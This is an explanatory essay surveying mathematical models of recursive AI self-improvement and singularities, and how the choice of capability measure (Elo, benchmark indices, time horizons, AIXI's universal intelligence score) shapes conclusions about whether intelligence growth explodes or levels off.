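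Suppose A follows an S-curve that starts at 1, initially grows by 10% a year and has a ceiling of 1,000. After 23 years it is at about 9.9, while an exponential would be at 10. No benchmark could reliably detect that difference. After 69 years the S-curve is at about 500 and the exponential is at about 1,000.

Growth can be explosive even if it has a ceiling. Adding the same braking term to the curve with an exponent of 2 gives dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K). With the same starting point and ceiling of 1,000, A takes nine years to rise from 1 to 10, and then 13 months to rise from 10 to 990. Ord argues more generally that a hyperbola, the curve that an exponent above 1 produces, might fit for only a short time and still describe most of the rise in capability.

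### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equations without a ceiling, all growth faster than exponential has led to a singularity. Ord shows that this only happens because they use powers of A. Suppose the speed of improvement is f(A), where f can be any formula that stays positive. The time A needs to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A), so the time it needs to climb from A₀ to infinity is

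t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If the total is infinite, A never gets there.

Counting doublings makes the test easier to understand. If f(A) is A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If f(A) is A log A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings since A was 1. Successive doublings then take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose total grows without limit. A therefore grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If f(A) is A(log A)², the times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, a series whose total stays below 2, so A again becomes infinite in finite time.

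A log A produces double exponential growth, which means that A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion. A would never become infinite, but that would make little practical difference to anyone living through this growth.

Ord thinks a growth rate of A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits a little from the others' work, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. But the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and growth would be slower than exponential if ideas became modestly harder to find.

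Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, had already proposed this formula in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. He argued that when the number of internet users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people but becomes only slightly more valuable to each. He doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. He found it difficult to justify an exponent above 1 and, in a remark that Ord quotes, did not see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he also dismissed discussions of infinity as "not relevant".

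In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ordinary exponential growth, with the rate of progress doubling every ten years, is enough to produce roughly that figure.

Sandberg is not convinced that Kurzweil's equations avoid the singularity. They give double exponential growth because they assume that the computing resources available for research grow exponentially regardless of how much people know. If knowledge also helped to increase those resources, Sandberg argues, the singularity would return, though a logarithmic effect would be too weak. But it is hard to see why better knowledge of how to make computers would have no effect on how many there are.

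### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The model in which computers double in speed after two years, then one year, then six months is Ord's simplified version. In the original, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, followed the size of the computer science community, c, counting both people and machines, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x. Both start at 1. His equations are

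dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

where R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The constant a makes x double every four years for as long as the community stays at its original size. If the community doubles, the doubling time falls to two years.

When R is 1, a year's spending at the original prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. When R is 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and when R is 0.01 it takes 21.51 years. A 99% cut in the budget delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because each dollar keeps buying more.

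Solomonoff didn't believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He called infinity "a bit high" but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, from relativity and cars to lasers and digital computers, all arriving in one year.

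Sandberg quotes two economists who reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which leaves them with exponential growth. He objects that a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg's view seems right, but it means that something the model leaves out will have to take over before the date of the singularity, so that date is not a forecast.

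Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered how machines might gradually take over the research from people. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. People working alone add knowledge at a steady rate, so V grows exponentially, as it had under Moore's law. If computers also contribute knowledge in proportion to their speed, the equation becomes

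dV/dt = V + V²

At first V² is negligible, so for most of its history the process would look like ordinary exponential growth. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers would contribute only 3% of the new knowledge ten years before the singularity, 25% four years before, and half two years before.

Moravec thought this version was "surely too optimistic", because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He therefore weakened the link between knowledge and speed. If total computing power is proportional only to the square of knowledge, the singularity remains. If it is directly proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. He had expected no singularity anywhere between these two cases, and the result seems to have surprised him.

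### Improvement that comes in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI model can't help design its successor until it is finished itself. Ord argues that this changes the conclusions considerably.

Suppose each generation takes a year and increases A by A². Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one year. The version with steps is still finite after any number of years, because it has taken finitely many steps and each added a finite amount. This would remain true if a faster-growing formula replaced A².

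To reach infinity, the process has to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. Ord's version of Solomonoff's model does this because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that all of them together take only 4 years. But by the twenty-first doubling, engineers would have only one minute to design, build and install a new generation of computers.

Suppose instead that no generation can take less than 3 months. Speed then doubles at months 24, 36, 42, 45 and 48, so by the end of year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. After that, speed doubles every 3 months, or sixteenfold each year, and by the end of year 10 computers are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start. There is no singularity with this 3-month minimum, though most people would still call the growth an explosion.

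### Ord's theorem

Ord proves exactly what a singularity requires when improvement comes in steps of varying length. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes and let ΔAₙ be the gain it brings. Then A has a singularity if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite total.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, all the generations finish by a definite date, and A passes every level before that date.

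Doing extremely well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. There is no singularity, because the times have no finite total. In another example, the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n¹·⁰¹, and there is a singularity even though the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

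Ord uses these examples to show that shortening the generations matters more for a singularity than increasing the gains. They also show that a process with a singularity may grow much more slowly, for a long time, than one without. Starting from 1, the process without a singularity goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two units of time. The process with a singularity needs more than nine units to gain 10, and becomes infinite only after about 100.

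Solomonoff's model easily meets Ord's conditions, because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Moravec found that the times also have a finite total under a much slower speedup, in which the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first and so takes 1/n² as long to design the next. The total is infinite if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

The doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each generation improves. In the example where every generation takes a year and adds A², the last step from 1,806 to 3,263,442 contains almost eleven doublings, so the doubling time has fallen to about five weeks. It will keep falling towards zero, but there will never be a singularity. A falling doubling time is a sign of super-exponential growth, but it does not show that the curve is heading for a vertical asymptote. The same caution applies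 to METR's time horizons, which have also been doubling faster.

### How an explosion might unfold

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loop, in which an AI rewrites the software tools around it, would soon stop producing gains unless the model itself also improved. AI could shorten the slower loops, such as training models and developing chips, but each would probably still have a minimum length.

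If each generation improves A by a fixed percentage, Ord thinks an explosion might go through the following phases:

0. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
1. AI does more and more of the work. Generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
2. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
3. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

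Solomonoff's model with the 3-month floor goes through phases 1 and 2. If the model also had a ceiling at a million times the original speed, computers would be getting close to that ceiling before the end of year 8. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, phase 2 would be a straight line.

This sequence seems more believable than either a permanent exponential or a curve that goes to infinity. But it depends on each generation bringing a similar percentage gain until A nears the ceiling. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, phase 1 could be short, and the growth rate could start falling before the generation time reaches its minimum.

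### A runaway that dies out

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines what happens when progress gets harder along the way. His central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people that each infected person infects. For AI, the number is

R = χa/σ

where a measures how much a small gain in AI capability could increase the productivity of later research. Some of that increase gets lost because people have to check the AI's work, or because it never makes its way into the next system, and χ is the fraction that survives. The number σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and the process amplifies itself. When R is below 1, the effect of the improvement fades.

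Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If χ, a and σ stay constant and the loop has no delay, his condition is equivalent to r > 1 in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ.

In the basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips makes progress faster but does not change R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a runaway, and a runaway can begin while progress still looks ordinary. Delay also limits how fast a runaway can go, because each pass through the loop can multiply an initial advantage by at most R, however much research a developer does. If R is 2 and the loop takes six months, the advantage can grow at most fourfold in a year.

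Burtsev then adds a limit, X, to the capability that the current approach to AI can reach. If x is the present level, research productivity without feedback is proportional to

(1 − x/X)^β

This makes σ equal to β/(X − x), which grows without limit as x approaches X. As long as the feedback itself stays finite, R must eventually fall below 1. In one of his scenarios, R starts at 1.5 and climbs to just over 2 as more of the AI's contributions survive the development process. It then drops below 1 about two-thirds of the way to the limit, which ends the runaway but doesn't undo the gains in capability.

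How much happens before then depends on the strength of the feedback. Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80% of the way. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak for R ever to reach 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he considers. The limit is the same in every case. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured a or σ well enough to say which scenario is closest to reality. The 72-year figure in particular depends heavily on where he puts superintelligence and how sharply he assumes progress gets harder.

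X may not be a final limit. A new kind of AI architecture could raise it and push R above 1 again. Progress would then come as a series of runaways, each ending as its approach reached its limit.

Several developers can together produce runaway growth that none of them could produce alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own R is 0.7, which is below 1, but R for the pair is 1.1. A regulator who inspected each laboratory separately would miss the runaway growth.

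### What measurements can settle

Jafari and colleagues hope to replace speculation about a singularity with tests that companies can run on their own records. A company would estimate the exponent, which measures how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, and raise the alarm if that speed rose more than proportionally.

Ord's analysis shows why such a test can't settle the question. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, and a company can only measure the growth it has already had. An exponent of 1.5 today could fall to 0.5 next year, or the reverse. Jafari and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, because it assumes that the fast growth continues at every higher level.

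Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kAʳ might wrongly conclude from the first three months that r was above 1 and that a singularity was coming.

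Even if the exponent never changed, it would be hard to measure accurately enough to predict long-run growth. If A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, it reaches 2.59 after ten years with an exponent of 0.9, 2.72 with an exponent of 1, and 2.87 with an exponent of 1.1. After a hundred years, the figures are about 1,000, about 22,000 and infinity. AI benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish these curves after ten years, and the shape of a curve can change with the choice of measure.

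Ord thinks measurement can still be useful. An exponent above 1 over the observable range is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would be useful even to someone who thinks infinity is irrelevant, because the minimum generation time helps determine how fast the machine-speed phase would be.

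## Why the answer depends on how intelligence is measured

Equations for the growth of A don't define A. Someone first has to turn an AI system's abilities into a number, and there are many ways to do it. Two people can agree on what each AI system in a series can do and on how the systems rank, but still draw curves with different shapes because they measure ability differently.

### Rankings and numbers

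Suppose three AI systems appear a year apart, each better than the last. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would suggest steady progress, scores of 1, 10 and 100 would suggest exponential growth, and scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would suggest that AI is approaching a limit of 1. All three sets of scores put the systems in the right order, so the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one set over the others.

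An ordinal measure gives only the order of things, while a cardinal measure also shows how much they differ. People can tell without a thermometer that tea is hotter than bathwater and bathwater is hotter than snow, but they need one to say by how much. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses temperature to illustrate how familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, can fix a scale. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal gaps are equal differences but zero is only a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length is on a ratio scale, because zero means no length.

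The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced these types of scale in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies them to AI. Each type allows different changes to the numbers. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves their order. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. That conversion keeps a straight line straight, whereas an order-preserving change can turn it into an exponential. Percentage growth requires a ratio scale, because a rise from 10 to 11 is a 10% gain only if zero means none of the quantity. Most models of self-improving AI describe percentage growth, so they assume a ratio scale, the most demanding of these types.

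### Turning a ceiling into infinity

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a world that contains only games of chess. Perfect play counts as an intelligence, I, of 1. At time t, the best program has an intelligence of t, so it approaches perfection as t approaches 1, and nothing explodes. But suppose that people measure intelligence by

1/(1 − I)

instead. The program's score is now 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The new scale has a mathematical singularity, although every game is the same as before.

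Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program with an intelligence of 0.501 is only slightly better than one with 0.500. For reliability, however, the new scale is often more useful. Success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% mean one failure in 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, an AI that gets 90% of steps right will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% it will finish 37% of jobs, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. The final improvement is only 0.9 percentage points, but it turns an AI that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues made a similar argument about language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

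Hutter also saw that small differences in intelligence near the upper limit might matter. In a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survives, much as a split second can decide a race. He admitted that the analogy was weak.

Conversely, any score A that rises without limit can be turned into a bounded one by converting it to A/(1 + A), which changes 1, 10 and 100 into 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99. Two accurate measures of the same progress can also differ in whether they have a limit. If an AI's failure rate halves every year, its success rate approaches a horizontal asymptote at 100%, while the number of tasks it completes per failure grows exponentially without limit, roughly doubling each year.

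Changing the scale cannot make a better system possible, though. No program can play noughts and crosses better than one that never loses, even if the scale gives that program an infinite score.

### Chess ratings

This happens easily with real measures, such as the chess ratings that made progress look linear in Thorstad's example. These Elo ratings are logarithms of strength, which Ord considers a more basic quantity. Strength is defined so that a player with three times an opponent's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 rating points a year. Ignoring draws, the results are as follows.

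| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three measures describe the same games, but only the percentage of games won levels off. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could just as well call the chess progress exponential. Walsh raises the same difficulty for intelligence in general, noting that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An argument for or against a singularity is therefore weak if it depends on progress being "linear" or "exponential" and gives no reason for preferring one scale.

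### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice between a quantity A and its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one of them grows without limit, the other does too, as is true of A and log A. Exponential growth in A is only linear growth in log A, but if one passes every level before some date, so does the other. Whether there is a singularity therefore doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

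The same goes for powers of A. If A follows the equation dA/dt = kAʳ and someone measures Aᵖ instead, where p is positive, the exponent changes from r to

1 + (r − 1)/p

An exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1 if the new measure is the square of A, and 1.4 if it is the square root. Changes of this kind never move the exponent across 1. Researchers who choose different measures of this kind will therefore get different exponents from the same history, but they will agree about whether the equation leads to infinity.

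One of Hutter's two scales stops at 1, while the other goes to infinity. Physicists use the term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes only from the way people measure something. A familiar example is Mercator's map of the world, which would put the North Pole infinitely far up the page even though the real distance to it is finite.

Ord's example is the black hole. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of one, the equations became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of Schwarzschild's coordinates, unlike the infinity at the black hole's centre, which remains in any coordinate system.

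Ord considers the average time between an AI's failures. If the AI stopped making mistakes on some kind of task on a certain date, that average would go to infinity, while the success rate would reach 100%. Ord concludes that a measure of AI capability could go to infinity in finite time without anything impossible happening. This qualifies the usual assumption that a singularity in a model is a sign that the model has broken down.

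Two measures can also diverge because one covers more kinds of ability. Effective compute might rise enormously while some abilities hardly improve. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, and that this works best when a computer can check the answers. More compute might therefore bring little improvement at work whose quality is hard to check. Models of self-improvement inspired by economists' equations mostly describe efficiency, so even runaway improvement in those models would not guarantee that AI overtook people at everything.

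### Measures that have to level off

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and developers usually report the percentage that a model gets right. The score can't go above 100%, and the highest achievable score may be lower if some of the official answers are wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark is saturated when leading models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better.

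In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on the practice problems. GSM8K could have shown almost none of this progress, because GPT-4 was already within eight points of the maximum score. An S-curve in scores on a single benchmark mostly reflects how hard the questions are, so it is poor evidence that AI itself is levelling off.

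Training loss also has a limit, in this case a lower one. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in its training text. It can't fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't reliably predict the next digit of a stranger's phone number. The part that no predictor can remove is called the irreducible loss.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the irreducible loss for their training text, the lowest prediction error any model could reach, at 1.69. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. By their formula, halving the distance to this minimum takes about 90 times as much compute. Progress looks very slow by this measure, but a small reduction in loss can accompany a noticeable improvement in test scores. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's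 model Gopher and 1.94 for its successor Chinchilla. On MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla nearly 68%.

Since then, loss has become an even poorer guide to intelligence, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems without making it better at predicting what people write. The floor on loss limits how well anyone can predict a particular body of text, but it is not a limit on intelligence.

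### An index with no top

To follow progress beyond the life of one benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through the tests they share with others.

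The scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of C. Adding the same amount to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving every α, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks in computer science, has a similar index, which sets the model Kimi K2.7 at 0.

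Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, and notes that the index, like Elo, has no maximum. Neither feature tells us how much better AI can get. If S stands for eᶜ and T for eᴰ, the formula becomes

Sᵅ/(Sᵅ + Tᵅ)

which predicts exactly the same scores. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. On the S scale, the same models improved exponentially, by about 73% a year. When Ho and colleagues converted capability into METR's time horizon, 0.55 units corresponded to a horizon about 7.6 times as long.

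*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a long-running dispute over such scales among specialists in educational testing. Some think the gaps between scores are meaningful because they reflect differences in the odds of a correct answer. Others reply that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order gives an equally valid model. The second group seems right about what the data can establish, although the odds scale is convenient and easy to interpret.

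Rankings are more reliable. *Messier* (2026) built a capability scale from its own collection of test results and compared its rankings, but not its values, with those on Epoch's scale. For 74 models, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero and a fixed length, but these minutes measure how long tasks take people, and difficulty for an AI need not rise in step with that. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR had assumed that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute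 horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that difficulty could also rise unevenly across longer tasks, so a sudden jump in the time horizon might come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI.

An AI's time horizon could in principle become infinite. Suppose that in every hour's worth of work, an AI has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. Halving that chance doubles the horizon, and removing it makes the horizon infinite. METR (2026) thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people, would have an infinite horizon. If so, the time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some stage.

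Ord thinks an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less compute. An infinite horizon doesn't even require perfect reliability. If an AI failed 30% of tasks regardless of their length, its success rate would never drop to METR's 50% mark, so its horizon would be infinite.

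Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would shorten generation times much, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not how fast it works.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, shows how unstable very long horizons can be. It defines the horizon as the point where the AI and human success curves cross, instead of using a fixed success rate. This gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The figure dropped to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that properly motivated engineers would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR tested. The estimated date when AI would match people moved much less, from early to late 2026.

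Even a time horizon of a few years would be hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback during it. The test was also becoming less able to measure stronger models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest ones.

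### Does intelligence have a natural unit?

If intelligence has no natural unit, "unlimited intelligence" has no clear meaning until we choose a measure. Wallmark and Wiberg (2025), in *The Bit Scale*, note that the usual scale for ability in test theory has no fixed unit or zero. *Position* (2025) adds that different theories of capability define different things, whose scores are not directly comparable. Ord finds the same disagreement about intelligence itself. For example, François Chollet regards it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system with more skills is not necessarily more intelligent.

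*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a unit of measurement from the theory of computation. The test asks AI models to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, which are the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements. An item's difficulty depends on the hints that enable a small reference model to continue the sequence. Each hint's length in bits is added to the logarithm of the number of steps the model then takes, and the lowest total is used. Each additional bit doubles the work of finding the answer by systematic search. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, so the scale has a true zero and no upper limit. On 51 sequences, twelve AI models succeeded less often as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.79.

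This is an advance on scales whose zero is chosen for convenience, but the result still depends on the reference model used to measure difficulty. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol fell to a third at 190 bits with one reference model and at 178 with another. With a weaker one the figure was 283, which is beyond the hardest sequence that reference model could measure. The choice of scale also remains open, because a steady gain in bits is an exponential gain in search work, and the theory doesn't settle which of these is the amount of intelligence.

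Another response is to measure what AI does in the world. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends looking at how much people use AI, what they would pay for it and how it affects the economy. These figures arrive later and are harder to collect than benchmark scores, but the essay argues that they are more meaningful than most of those scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies part of this idea in a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. The index relies on a capability scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, but the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the index.

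Economic value has a clear unit, money, and is a good way to measure AI's consequences, but it can't show whether intelligence has a ceiling very well because it also depends on factors other than intelligence. If AI designed a thousand times as many promising drugs but clinical trials stayed as slow as they are now, the number of new treatments would hardly change. The value of AI in medicine might level off while its skill at chemistry kept rising. In a winner-takes-all market, on the other hand, a tiny lead in skill could be worth a fortune.

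For self-improvement, the most useful real-world measure may be how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory with AI's help builds in one year a system that people alone would have needed ten years to build. The speed-up is tenfold whatever scale is used to score the system, because it compares only the time taken to build the same system. People who think intelligence has no natural unit can therefore accept this measure too. Its main difficulty is that nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without AI. It also doesn't show whether intelligence has a ceiling. If people alone would have reached one in fifty years, a laboratory with a constant tenfold speed-up would reach it in five.

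## The best possible agent and whether machines can approach it

For some games, we know the best possible way to play. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 300,000 possible games, so a computer can go through all of them and work backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The remaining positions are draws. This gives a best move for every situation.

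The same method, minimax search, would give perfect play in chess. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, far too many to search. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter therefore treats perfect chess as a limit that programs can approach but in practice never reach. He grants that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Perfect players could still differ in how fast they found their moves.

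Outside games, an agent has to discover how the world works while acting in it, and the world may hold endlessly many kinds of problems. Hutter thinks that intelligence might then have no upper limit. To find out, we first need a definition of intelligence that applies in every possible world.

### A score over every possible environment

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared many psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but different environments reward different things, so chess, a maze and a day at the office all fit the scheme.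 The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, and the sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
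- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, an agent that always guesses one can expect a total of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for an agent that always guesses two. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and adjust.

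The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer.

The score ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the score. A basic program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. Looking ahead also helps. In an environment modelled on a playground, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, none for climbing, and a large one for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward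 stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. This limit is partly a convention, because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards to avoid choosing how heavily to count the distant future. Rescaling the scores would change the limit, but there would still be a best possible agent.

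### The agent at the top

Hutter had already defined the top-scoring agent, AIXI, in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit what it has seen so far. It works out what might follow each possible action, assuming that it will also choose its later actions in the best way, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the score measures expected reward, no agent can score higher. This ceiling follows from the definition and does not by itself show how far real machines can go.

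AIXI learns from very little evidence. It predicts by a method that Solomonoff published in 1964. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes this method makes on a sequence of 0s and 1s is limited by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most on the order of 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

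In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes informally how AIXI would learn chess if told only whether it had won or lost. At first it would make illegal moves and lose every game. It would soon learn which moves are legal, then which positions lose, and would last longer before losing. Surviving 40 moves against a master would already be an achievement. Eventually it would win a game by luck, or guess that checkmating the opponent brings a reward, since being checkmated brings a penalty. Once it knew all the rules, it would play by minimax search and beat every grandmaster.

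*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, stresses that AIXI gets the highest reward on average, but not in every environment. In some environments, a much less intelligent agent would do better. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For the first twelve, a player who says yes gets the note. On the thirteenth, the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have learned by then to keep saying yes, but a less intelligent one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

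Ord's point that an intelligence explosion could stall well short of perfect reasoning also means that two explosions might end at different levels.

### Getting closer without knowing how close

No program can calculate what AIXI would do. One obstacle is Kolmogorov complexity, which a program can approach but not compute. Suppose someone wants to know the complexity of a string of a million digits:

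1. They start with a program that simply contains the digits and prints them. Its length is the first guess.
2. They run every shorter program side by side, giving each a little more time in every round.
3. Whenever one of these prints the string and stops, its length becomes the new guess if it is lower than the old one.

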